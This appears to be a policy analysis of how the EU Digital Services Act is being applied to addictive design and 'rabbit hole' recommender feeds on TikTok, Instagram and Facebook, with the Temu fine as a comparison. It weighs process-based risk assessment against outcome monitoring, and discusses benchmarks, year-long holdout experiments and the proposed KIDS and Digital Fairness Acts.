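The Commission wants TikTok to change the "basic design" of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. "Over time" could mean phasing out infinite scroll over some months, or stopping the scroll after someone has used it for a while. The request to adapt the recommender is even less specific, as the Commission did not name any signal that TikTok should use more or less.

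### November 2026: rabbit holes

Nine months later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* was more specific. It describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers vulnerable adults and minors especially at risk.

The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately examine how its algorithm could draw users into such sequences. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, the Commission points to the engagement signals. TikTok had already acknowledged the role of these signals in its 2025 report, so the dispute is mainly about whether the company investigated the consequences.

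The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to mitigate risk because its measures to diversify the feed do not sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. It also alleges that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users explicitly ask for.

The Commission gave four examples of changes it expects, which Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* quotes:

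- rely more on users' explicit preferences;
- stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations;
- make the user controls more accessible and easier to use;
- test the algorithm regularly.

An unnamed Commission official told Politico that this was the first time the Commission had directly confronted engagement-based recommender systems, according to *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The February findings had already included the recommender among the addictive features, so the official's claim is true only in the sense that the recommender is now the main subject.

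The officials also said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without profiling that Article 38 requires, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). That would be about 340,000 of TikTok's monthly users in the EU in early 2025, too few for the alternative feed to do much against rabbit holes.

### What ending viewing time would change

A simplified version of the ranking formula shows how the first two changes could work. Suppose TikTok scores a video by taking the probability that a user watches it to the end, adding twice the probability that they like it, and subtracting the probability that they press "not interested". Suppose also that a teenager has pressed that button on several dieting videos but still tends to watch them when they appear.

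| | Dieting video | Football video |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a full viewing | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a like | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "not interested" | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Score under the original formula | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Score if "not interested" counts double | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Score without viewing time | −0.16 | 0.09 |

The original formula ranks the dieting video first even though the teenager has asked not to see such videos. Either change puts the football video first. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the problem the Commission describes, in which a user's stated wish counts for less than viewing time.

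Suppose another teenager, who has an eating disorder, likes these videos and looks for more. She has a 0.30 probability of pressing "like" and a 0.01 probability of pressing "not interested". With viewing time left out of the score, the dieting video still scores 0.59, well ahead of the football video. Relying on stated preferences would help the first teenager but not the second, who may be in more danger.

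TikTok would have to limit repetition regardless of a user's preferences to protect her. The Commission criticises TikTok's existing measures against repetition as too weak, but none of the four examples it gives is a stricter limit. Regular testing might lead TikTok to adopt one. The company could argue that if it stopped using viewing time, it would depend more on likes, comments and shares, which many users rarely give and some creators deliberately provoke.

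### TikTok's denial and its right of reply

TikTok rejects both sets of findings. In February a spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the company said the Commission's statements were inaccurate and distorted the platform's architecture. TikTok did not identify a particular error in either statement, although it may be saving its evidence for the written reply.

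The Commission has not yet adopted a final decision that TikTok could appeal, although Cybernews describes that reply as an appeal. TikTok can dispute the evidence, propose changes that the Commission might accept in place of a fine, or do both. If the Commission adopts a final decision, TikTok could challenge it in the EU's General Court.

TikTok has settled two DSA disputes by offering commitments, one over TikTok Lite and one over advertising. A settlement over the feed would be harder because it would affect how much people use the app. Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that the Commission was unlikely to accept changes from TikTok because the Commission's findings suggested that existing steps, such as screen-time limits, were insufficient.

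TikTok has a strong reason to try, because the maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide sales. Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum about $11 billion. The Commission's fines under the DSA have been far smaller.

### Instagram and Facebook

The Commission opened its case against Meta on 16 May 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design on 10 July 2026. The findings, set out in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), resemble the February findings against TikTok, but the Commission alleges a more basic failure to assess. It writes that Meta did not consider certain features, including personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll. This fits Isola's observation that Meta's 2025 reports contained no dedicated analysis of engagement-driven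 design.

Meta also allegedly disregarded available information on how long minors use the services at night, and on how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. On mitigation, the Commission found that users can easily dismiss the time-management tools, even those that Meta switches on by default for teenagers. It considers the parental controls effective only for parents with enough technical knowledge and time. Tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page do not seem to reduce the risk sufficiently either.

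The Commission wants Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The last request leaves Meta far more choice than TikTok would have if it had to stop using viewing time in its recommender. The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram separately, and may make more specific requests there too.

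### Rewards, elections and online shops

The quickest case was about TikTok Lite's rewards programme, which gave users points for activities such as watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 and announced that it intended to suspend the programme provisionally. On 5 August, 105 days later, it made TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme binding.

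The central question was whether TikTok had assessed the risks before launch, so the Commission did not need to wait to see whether anyone became addicted. Because TikTok settled, the case did not establish how large a change must be to count as critical, or whether the duty to assess risks beforehand covers a major change to ranking in an existing app.

The Commission opened another case against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. It is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender through coordinated or automated activity, and how the company handled political advertising. Politico counted five sets of findings against TikTok by November 2026, none of which concerns Romania.

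In January 2026 the Commission extended its older investigation of X to the platform's recommender system, including a planned switch to one based on Grok. In February it opened proceedings against the online shop Shein, partly over the transparency of Shein's recommender and the points and rewards it gives users for engagement.

### The fine on Temu

On 28 May 2026, the Commission issued the first final decision on a risk assessment, fining Temu €200 million for failing to assess diligently the risk that illegal products posed to consumers. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and seriously underestimated how often customers come across illegal products.

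In the same decision, the Commission also found that Temu had not properly assessed how its recommendations, and the influencers it pays to promote products, could spread illegal items further. The Commission has thus applied Article 34(2) to a recommender in a final decision, though the case concerned illegal goods on a shopping platform.

If the Commission applied the same standard to social media, a company would have to support a rating with evidence from its own service, such as the share of teenagers who receive long runs of similar videos, rather than general remarks about how people use feeds. Temu disagrees with the decision and told Jahangir that it was considering its options (*EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026).

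### The evidence in each case

The Commission lists the main evidence behind its findings on addictive design in the same words for TikTok and Meta. Its list for Temu is rather different.

| Evidence | Addictive design at TikTok and Meta | Temu |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own risk assessments | Yes | Yes |
| Replies to information requests | Yes | Yes |
| Internal data and documents | Yes | Not listed |
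| Scientific research | Yes | Not listed |
| Interviews with experts | Yes, including on behavioural addiction | Not listed |
| Tests for the Commission | Not listed | Yes, by an independent organisation |
| Data from other authorities | Not listed | Yes, from customs and market surveillance |

The lists are not exhaustive, so the Commission may have run tests on TikTok or Instagram without mentioning them. In the Temu test, a mystery shopping exercise, an independent organisation bought chargers and baby toys on the site and checked their safety. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic tests, which gave the Commission direct evidence that Temu had underestimated the risk.

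An equivalent for a feed would be an algorithmic audit. The Commission could also demand the exposure figures for real teenagers, and may well have done so, since it used TikTok's internal data. But its press releases on addictive design contain no figures, and the preliminary findings are not public, so outsiders can't judge how strong the internal evidence is.

Asked whether feeds that lead users down rabbit holes could also contribute to radicalisation, a Commission official answered that the evidence was strongest on mental health, Világgazdaság reports. This suggests that the investigators chose their focus by the strength of the evidence, so the absence of findings on radicalisation or polarisation does not mean the Commission judged the feed harmless in those respects.

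### Did the Commission have to prove harm?

Because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects, the Commission has to show that TikTok should have foreseen a risk and did not assess it diligently. It does not have to show that the app made a particular teenager ill, or even that teenagers who use it are unhappier on average. If TikTok had figures on night-time use and left them out of its assessment, the omission could support a finding against the company even if nobody knows how much sleep users lose because of the app.

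The Commission's wording reflects this. It wrote in November that repeated exposure "may have serious negative effects on users' well-being", and in February that the addictive features "could" cause harm. Jahangir observed the same approach in the Temu and Meta cases, where the Commission examined how companies build and justify their assessments as well as the harm that follows.

Article 35 also requires safeguards to be effective. An official quoted by 24 Chasa said that mitigation measures must have a real effect and that TikTok's do not. To prove this, the Commission needs evidence of what the safeguards do, such as how often people dismiss a reminder or how many dieting videos still reach someone who has pressed "not interested". It doesn't need evidence of depression, so a company could breach Article 35 if its safeguard fails to reduce exposure, even if the effect of that exposure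 is still disputed.

The size of the harm matters when the Commission chooses a remedy. Safeguards must be proportionate, and no longer using viewing time as a signal would be a drastic change for an app whose users mostly just watch. TikTok could cite experiments that found altered feeds had little or no average effect on well-being. The Commission could reply that averages hide effects on vulnerable users, and that most of those experiments studied only adults on other platforms. The amount of a fine also depends on the gravity of the breach, which is easier to establish if someone has measured the harm.

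Legal commentators disagree about how solid the Commission's position is. A March post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) said the February findings might be a "game-changer" for users' well-being because they moved the focus from illegal posts to platform design. In July, Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argued that the legal basis of the findings against Meta is contestable and that the findings are better understood as strategic and symbolic.

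The DSA mentions behavioural addiction only in a recital, which leaves some doubt about what it requires of TikTok. Article 34's wording on well-being and recommender design seems enough to require TikTok to assess the risk, but it is less certain that it also requires one particular change to the ranking. No EU court can rule on this until the Commission adopts a final decision.

### The pace of enforcement

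Temu's case took about nine months to reach preliminary findings and nearly 19 months to reach a fine. TikTok's case took longer than that just to reach preliminary findings on addictive design. Investigators can send a charger to a laboratory, but to assess a feed they have to understand a changing algorithm, read the research on compulsive use and interpret a duty that no court has explained.

Politics may also have slowed the work. Jóźwiak cites the law's complexity, but also trade negotiations with the United States and the war in Ukraine, which made the Commission's position more delicate. Computer Weekly notes that a US House committee published a report accusing the EU of censorship a few days before the February findings. None of this proves that the Commission delayed a particular case, and it has since accused Meta, an American company.

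Világgazdaság stresses that the Commission has accused TikTok five times without fining it, but one of those accusations led to binding changes and three date from 2026. Temu's fine came about ten months after its preliminary findings. At that speed, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come around December 2026 and one on rabbit holes around September 2027, though a single case about unsafe products is a weak basis for predicting either date.

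Even a final decision does not change a feed immediately. Temu had three months to submit an action plan. The Board then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide on the plan and set a period for carrying it out. Slaughter and May notes that a company that fails to comply may have to make periodic penalty payments. A company can also challenge a decision in court, as X has done over its fine.

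A child who was 13 when the Commission opened its case against TikTok was 15 or 16 when the Commission published its findings on rabbit holes. If the rest of the case moves as quickly as Temu's, she will be 17 when the Commission approves a plan to change the feed.

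## Can rules about process catch a harm that is not yet measurable?

The main attraction of regulating process is that the Commission could accuse TikTok and Meta without first proving that a feed had made anyone ill. Critics distrust this approach because a company can follow the process while its users' health gets worse. Process rules can probably catch a harm that nobody can measure yet, but only if they make companies measure something that precedes the harm, such as how many teenagers get feeds full of distressing videos. Articles 34 and 35 don't name any such measure, but researchers and the Commission have proposed several ways to address this omission.

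### The case for regulating the process

A regulator that waits for proof of a slow harm will act too late to protect the people already harmed. Food inspectors check the temperature of a restaurant's fridge before anyone falls ill, and the DSA's duty to deal with foreseeable risks similarly allows regulators to act before harm is proven. The Commission settled the TikTok Lite case within four months, without first having to establish how many users were addicted.

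Process rules also make the company that holds the data responsible for looking for harm. TikTok can look up how many 14-year-olds use the app at two in the morning, whereas an outside researcher might need years to find out. If regulators had to prove harm before a company had any duty, the company would be safest if it never looked for harm. Under Article 34, failing to look can itself be a breach, as the fine on Temu showed.

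The yearly cycle should help catch such harms too. In *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*, Broughton Micova and Enstone (2024) expected the first reports to disappoint but wanted outsiders to push for better ones every year. They suggested comparing safeguards across similar services, for instance to learn whether asking users what they want to see reduces the risks of an engagement-based feed. A safeguard that worked on one platform could then become the standard for the others. A yearly assessment can also cover products that lawmakers did not foresee.

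Some evidence suggests that companies respond to audits. Broughton Micova (2024), in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, gives two examples from the first audits. LinkedIn's auditor criticised what the company told users about reports and removals, and the limits it placed on complaints. LinkedIn promised to fix both by early 2025. Meta's auditor objected that its transparency reports lacked accuracy figures, and Meta had added them by the time the audit came out. The duties in both cases have a fairly clear test, so the examples support Broughton Micova's claim that audits might change how companies handle systemic risk if expectations were more explicit.

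### Who picks the measures, and do they matter?

The Knight Georgetown Institute doubts that platforms can establish effective and comparable measures on their own. Platforms may also choose measures poorly because, as Broughton Micova and Enstone argue, the reports are a compliance exercise, which gives companies an incentive to concentrate on what they control most, such as enforcing their own terms of use.

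Differences between services are a good reason to let companies add measures of their own. Late-night viewing, for example, matters on TikTok and hardly at all on LinkedIn, and each company knows its own product best. But these differences don't justify letting companies choose every measure, since the Commission could require TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to report the same three figures and let each company choose the rest.

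A related complaint is that the assessments produce paperwork instead of results. Broughton Micova calls them compliance documents, in which companies try to show that they are doing their best. Meta and Google set benchmarks for enforcing their terms fairly, but she found that the benchmarks contained intentions and definitions rather than targets.

The best reply is that written assessments give a regulator something to check. Without one from TikTok, the Commission could not have objected that the assessment left out figures on night-time use. This supports requiring the documents, but it does not justify the speed at which the Commission acts on them.

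### Is "systemic risk" too vague to enforce?

Hacker and colleagues collect several versions of this objection:

- Griffin argues that turning such broad concepts into concrete measures involves value judgements and power struggles between regulators, companies, experts and campaigners.
- Kaesling and Wolf show how hard it is to tell a systemic risk from a local one.
- Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem", in which different disciplines model the same risk in incompatible ways and nobody has a principled method for choosing between them.
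- Palumbo asks how much political discretion the law hands over, and to whom. Financial regulators work with fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators, which the DSA lacks.

Three experts could rate the same feed of distressing videos differently without any of them making a mistake. A computer scientist might count how many similar videos appear in a row, a psychologist might survey users' moods, and a lawyer might ask whether the feed interferes with the rights of the child.

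But a definition of systemic risk tight enough to satisfy the critics might exclude rabbit holes, which the DSA's open list includes with little difficulty. One of the most cited definitions in finance, by Kaufman and Scott, is "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", and a feed that makes 37,000 teenagers miserable doesn't break any system. Hacker and colleagues' criteria are broader (scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity). A rabbit hole would fit the scale criterion well, and also complexity, because of the feedback between user and feed. It would fit collective harm less well, because that means damage beyond the sum of what happens to individuals.

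Hacker and colleagues, who criticize both laws, still think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the EU's AI Act. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models and to effects on the EU market. The DSA does neither, so it covers an old recommender that harms people without affecting that market.

The vagueness is easier to tolerate in the list of risks than in the duty to act on them. It is reasonable to ask a company to think about well-being in general, but the company can't know whether it has done enough about distressing videos until somebody sets a limit on their number.

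### Lawful speech

An open-ended duty might also push platforms to suppress lawful posts. The recitals extend the assessments to lawful information. A company can be fined for underestimating a risk, but it will often go unpunished for hiding too many lawful posts, because the people who would have seen them don't know what they missed. A US House committee has gone further and accused the EU of censorship.

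The worry is realistic for distressing videos in particular, because automated classifiers make mistakes. If 5,000 of every 100,000 videos are distressing, a classifier that finds 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others will flag 4,500 distressing videos and 4,750 harmless ones. More than half of the videos that the platform then pushes down the ranking are harmless, and many of those may be about recovering from depression or helping a friend.

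Defenders of the rules can point out that Article 34 lists freedom of expression among the rights it covers, and that Article 35 requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they choose a safeguard. In principle, a company can therefore also breach the DSA by suppressing too much speech. The Commission's cases about feeds have all concerned too little protection from harm, so nobody knows how seriously it would take a case about excessive suppression.

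A better defence is that many feed safeguards don't single out any opinion or remove any post. The changes the Commission suggested to TikTok in November, such as dropping viewing time as a signal, would leave every video online. A limit on repetition does affect reach, but each video could still go to users who haven't just watched four like it. The objection is strongest when a company responds to a vague duty with moderation, and weakest when it changes autoplay or its ranking weights.

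### What outcome monitoring would need

An alternative to rules about process is to monitor the harm itself and intervene when it rises. This requires a baseline from before the change, a consistent way of measuring the harm, a comparison group to show what would have happened without the change, and a threshold at which somebody must act. These requirements are much easier to meet for a feed's content than for its users' feelings.

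| Requirement | Distress among teenagers | Distressing videos in teenagers' feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Surveys from before the change, which may not exist | Logs from the week before the change |
| Stable measure | The same questions every year | The same themes and the same classifier |
| Comparison group | Similar teenagers on another feed, perhaps for years | A test group for two weeks |
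| Threshold for action | A decline that people agree is too large | A share of the feed that people agree is too large |

Monitoring distress alone catches delayed harms too late. If a harm takes three years to appear and the regulator wants two annual surveys to rule out a fluke, the regulator won't confirm the harm until the fourth or fifth year. By then, the platform may have long since replaced the version of the feed that caused it.

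Monitoring outcomes also fails when a harm has many causes. Suppose that a feed raises the share of distressed teenagers by 2 percentage points while better school counselling lowers it by 3. The survey shows an improvement of 1 point, and nobody investigates the feed. In another country, harder exams might raise distress by 3 points and trigger an investigation of a feed that had no effect. Chance can also cause false alarms. A regulator who tracks 40 independent measures at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two in a year when nothing has changed.

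It makes sense to set the early threshold on exposure and use slower surveys to check whether that exposure does harm. A fridge thermometer is useful because people already know which temperatures make food dangerous. Nobody knows how much exposure to sad videos is harmful, if any, so a limit would have to start as a cautious guess. If long experiments later found that repeated exposure did no harm, the regulator should relax the limit.

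### Metrics and year-long tests

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for measuring long-run effects. The Knight Georgetown Institute convened the 16-person working group that wrote it, which included Stray and Sigerson, whose research on long-run effects came up earlier. The group wrote its core recommendations with American law in mind and added stronger ones for other jurisdictions.

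Under their plan, each platform would run holdout experiments continuously, each lasting at least 12 months, and start a new holdout group every year. It would freeze the group's version of the service at the start and give everyone else the year's changes. It would compare how many people in each group still used the service after one, six and twelve months, what they said in surveys, and how they did on measures of harm such as well-being or conflict. The aggregate results would be public, and an independent auditor would examine the experiment every year.

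The holdout group should be representative, but with extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users. It should also be large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, which doesn't take many people when measuring exposure. Suppose 2% of teenagers on the frozen feed have a week in which more than a quarter of their videos are distressing, compared with 3% on the new feed. With about 3,800 teenagers in each group, the platform would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and it could count the videos in its logs without surveying anyone.

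A test like this could have shown whether a year of changes to TikTok's feed made repeated exposure worse. It would have missed repeated exposure that already existed, because the frozen feed would cause it too. If 3% of teenagers were in rabbit holes in January and 3% still were in December, the difference between the groups would be zero.

Moehring and colleagues also make an exception for changes that aim to reduce direct and immediate harms, such as the worsening of eating disorders, without raising engagement or revenue. Platforms may give both groups in the experiment these changes. This exception is humane, but it means the experiment can't show how well a stricter limit on distressing videos works. TikTok would need a separate test of exposure to measure that, though the test could be short.

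Companies could also game the comparison by not updating the models behind the frozen feed, which would then get worse and make the new feed look good. Under the plan, auditors therefore examine both systems. Long holdouts are at least feasible. Meta withheld advertisements from some users for years, and Twitter withheld its personalised feed from some of its users. Twitter's holdout made possible the study on political amplification that X later cited in its risk assessment.

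Like the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, the working group wants platforms to disclose the weights of their signals by quartile. But a company could disguise a weight by changing its units. If a platform adds 0.6 points per minute of predicted viewing, it can report 0.01 points per second without changing the ranking at all. Moehring and colleagues would therefore multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal, a measure of how much it varies between videos. If that is 0.5 minutes, or 30 seconds, the result is the same either way:

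0.6 × 0.5 = 0.01 × 30 = 0.3

Anyone could have used such figures to check whether TikTok gave viewing time more weight than "not interested", as the Commission alleged in November 2026, but not to find out how many people got distressing feeds as a result.

Outside the United States, the group would also require platforms to measure and publish the total harm to at-risk populations. One of its suggestions is to survey older users about their experiences on the platform when they were younger. This suits slow harms, although people may remember their feeds poorly. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) also suggests that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control. Widespread regret would be a warning about a feed, but a regulator wouldn't know from it which part of the feed to change.

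In its separate brief on the DSA, the institute asks that risk assessments include product teams' goals and the combined results of their experiments. If TikTok did limit how much its safety tools could reduce viewing time, as American plaintiffs allege, European regulators and readers could have learned this from the company's own report under such a requirement.

The plan's weakest point is that it doesn't make a company withdraw a change that turned out badly. Moehring and colleagues expect publicity to motivate platforms to show that their changes were good for users, which may work for a company that worries about its reputation.

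### Benchmarks for good mitigation

In 2023 Broughton Micova, a professor of communications policy at the University of East Anglia, and Andrea Calef called for benchmarks that define what "good" looks like in each area of risk. Each benchmark would be a result that a safeguard should achieve. When a company reports an activity, such as dispersing distressing videos, readers could use the benchmark to judge whether the activity was enough.

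She has since developed benchmarks for terrorist content. In them, she balances targets for preventing exposure against targets for fundamental rights, and calls for transparency about platforms' relations with police and other authorities. She did not find enough evidence in the first reports and audits to tell whether companies had set any rights targets.

Nobody seems to have written such a pair of targets for distressing videos, but it might look like this:

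- In any week, no more than 0.5% of users aged 13 to 17 get a feed in which over a quarter of the videos are distressing.
- No more than one in ten of the videos that the platform pushes down as distressing turn out to be harmless when people check a random sample.

If TikTok had to meet only the first target, it could do so by hiding every video that mentions sadness. The classifier in the earlier example would miss the second target by a wide margin, because more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Having both targets therefore also partly answers the free-expression objection.

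These targets would have replaced the label "Medium" in TikTok's 2025 assessment with two numbers and a pass or a fail. Less exposure to terrorist content is nearly always better because most of it is illegal, but a sad video can comfort one viewer and harm another, which makes the numbers hard to choose. Before anyone agrees on the ideal level, a regulator could publish several platforms' figures side by side and ask the platforms with the worst figures to explain them.

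Comparison across platforms also matters because users may move elsewhere when a service becomes safer, a possibility Broughton Micova and Enstone want researchers to study. TikTok could meet its target because its most vulnerable teenage users had left for a less safe app, where they would be no better off.

### A decision tree for assessors

One difficulty is that assessors don't follow the same steps. In *Click, Branch, Audit*, a preprint from September 2026, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues offer a free browser-based tool that takes assessors through eight stages. The researchers developed it in three workshops with mostly academic participants, and one of its two test cases is compulsive use of TikTok among minors.

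For distressing videos, an assessor using the tool would first confirm that the DSA applies, describe the service, and then select the recommender as the subsystem to examine. The assessor would next identify who is affected by considering how the subsystem can put people in a vulnerable position, rather than by treating fixed groups as vulnerable. An adult who has just lost a parent could count as vulnerable, even though TikTok's assessment would place them with adults in general.

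The assessor then names the rights at stake, such as the rights of the child, judges how serious the interference is and asks whether it is justified. After that, the tool records severity, duration and reversibility and, separately, the effect on well-being. A short run of sad videos and a feed that stays sad for six months would get different scores.

This would have made it much harder for TikTok to leave repeated exposure without a separate rating, but an assessor without exposure figures would still have had to guess what the rating should be. The tool also covers only the part of Article 34 on fundamental rights, so it addresses physical and mental well-being only indirectly.

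Sekwenz and colleagues ask for explicit thresholds for each category of risk. They take the idea from auditing, where a threshold marks the point at which errors would affect the auditor's conclusions. Such a threshold does not set a level of harm at which a company must change its feed.

They also had a language model fill in the tool in the role of different institutions for their other test case, about sexualised AI images. The simulated compliance team rated most interferences as milder than the others did. On consumer protection, the simulated auditor found no infringement, while the simulated campaign group found a serious one. The researchers stress that these results are synthetic and not empirical evidence. At most, they illustrate the convergence problem, since institutions filling in the same form can still reach different answers.

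### Direct rules on design

The Commission has meanwhile proposed to regulate some features directly. It published proposals for the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*) and for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Neither was law in early December, because the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on both. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) gives no timeline for the Digital Fairness Act.

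The Digital Fairness Act would update consumer law for all kinds of businesses. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that its rules on addictive design would require that users can switch off features such as autoplay and notifications unrelated to their own activity. A breach would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to show that the feature was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions, a step that has slowed enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*.

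That removes the problem of proof, but the remedy is weak for distressing videos. Suppose a user turns off autoplay and watches 300 videos a day instead of 400. If a quarter are distressing, the user sees 75 of them instead of 100. That reduction is worthwhile, but each video is still as likely to be distressing as before. Most people may never turn autoplay off, just as hardly anyone on TikTok chooses the feed without profiling.

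Several members of the European Parliament object on these grounds. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, calls the opt-out a "historic mistake" in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Social Democrats want recommendations without personalisation to be the default and addictive features to stay off until a user agrees to them. That would reach far more people than an opt-out, but users who benefit from personalisation would lose it unless they found the setting to turn it on.

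Apple, Google and TikTok objected to the proposed Digital Fairness Act in the public consultation, arguing that existing EU law already covers these harms (European Policy Centre, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*). They have a point about overlap, since the DSA already covers manipulative interfaces and addictive design. But DSA enforcement has taken years to produce provisional findings about autoplay, so a plain rule could still help. If the two laws conflict, the DSA would prevail (Legal 500, *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

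The KIDS Act is stricter and addresses repeated exposure more directly. Article 9 bars social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, and lists examples such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) describes this as turning parts of the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors into binding rules. The protections would apply to every user unless the platform has established that they are over 18, so a child who merely entered a false birth date would still be protected.

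The proposal also bans profiling-based feeds that draw minors into rabbit holes of harmful content, according to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*. The Brussels Times' *New EU plan seeks sweeping restrictions on under-18s' use of social media* describes a ban on profiling-based feeds in general. The narrower reading seems more likely, because both articles say minors must be able to tune and reset their recommendations, and a feed without personalisation would have little to tune.

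On the narrower reading, somebody still has to decide when a feed has become a rabbit hole. Very large platforms would have to prove that their services are safe by design and submit a compliance plan to the Commission and an independent auditor. The ban would therefore still rely on a process, though one with a stricter starting point. Had the ban been in force, TikTok would have had to show that its feed did not trap minors in distressing videos, and the Commission would have had 90 days to investigate non-compliance. But without an agreed measure, TikTok could have offered its removal figures again.

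### Four tests for any regime

Whatever mix of these ideas the EU adopts, its chances with slow harms depend on four questions.

**Does the assessment name the harm early?** The description has to be specific enough for two people to agree whether a feed contains the harm. "A week in which over a quarter of a minor's videos are distressing" is specific enough, even if the right proportion turns out to be different, but "online engagement risks" is too vague. The assessment also has to include this description once the harm is foreseeable, before an investigation has forced the company to discuss it.

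One test of a process rule is whether it sets a baseline, which requires someone to make a count before the next change to the feed and keep the figure. For most platforms, the best time to do this passed years ago. A count made now would still show whether things get better or worse, but not how much harm the feed had already done.

A risk assessment should follow the same measure over years, but when a company improves its classifier, the new figures may no longer be comparable with the old ones. If the old classifier finds distressing feeds among 2% of teenagers and its replacement finds them among 3% in the same week, the difference comes from the change of classifier. The company should run both for a while and publish both figures, so that readers can tell whether a rise is due to the better classifier or to worse feeds.

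The rules should state in advance what the company must do when the figure passes a certain level, for example tighten its limit on repetition within a month. Otherwise the company can respond to a bad figure each year by promising another study.

| Proposal | Names the harm early | Fixes a baseline | One measure over years | Action at a set point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long holdouts and metrics | Partly; platforms define the measures of harm | Yes, a feed frozen every year | Partly; platforms may change the measures | No, only publicity |
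| Benchmarks for mitigation | Yes, in each area of risk | Only if someone collects starting figures | Yes, if the targets stay the same | Partly; a target, but no fixed consequence |
| Decision-tree toolkit | Yes, if the assessor thinks of it | No | Partly; the scales stay the same, the evidence may not | No |
| Digital Fairness Act | Names features, not exposure | No | No | Yes, the duty applies from the start |
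| EU KIDS Act | Yes, for minors | No | No | Partly; a ban, but no defined level |

The approaches in the table mostly fill each other's gaps. A benchmark could supply the level that the KIDS Act leaves undefined, logs could supply the baseline, and yearly holdouts could show whether the level was set correctly. The Commission would not need to wait for all of this, because counting distressing feeds takes only weeks.

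A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. If they must act once 1% of teenagers are affected, a platform might be content with 0.9%, which is 90,000 people among 10 million teenage users. The regulator could lower the threshold each year, or add a second one for the worst-affected users, such as those for whom more than half of the feed is distressing.
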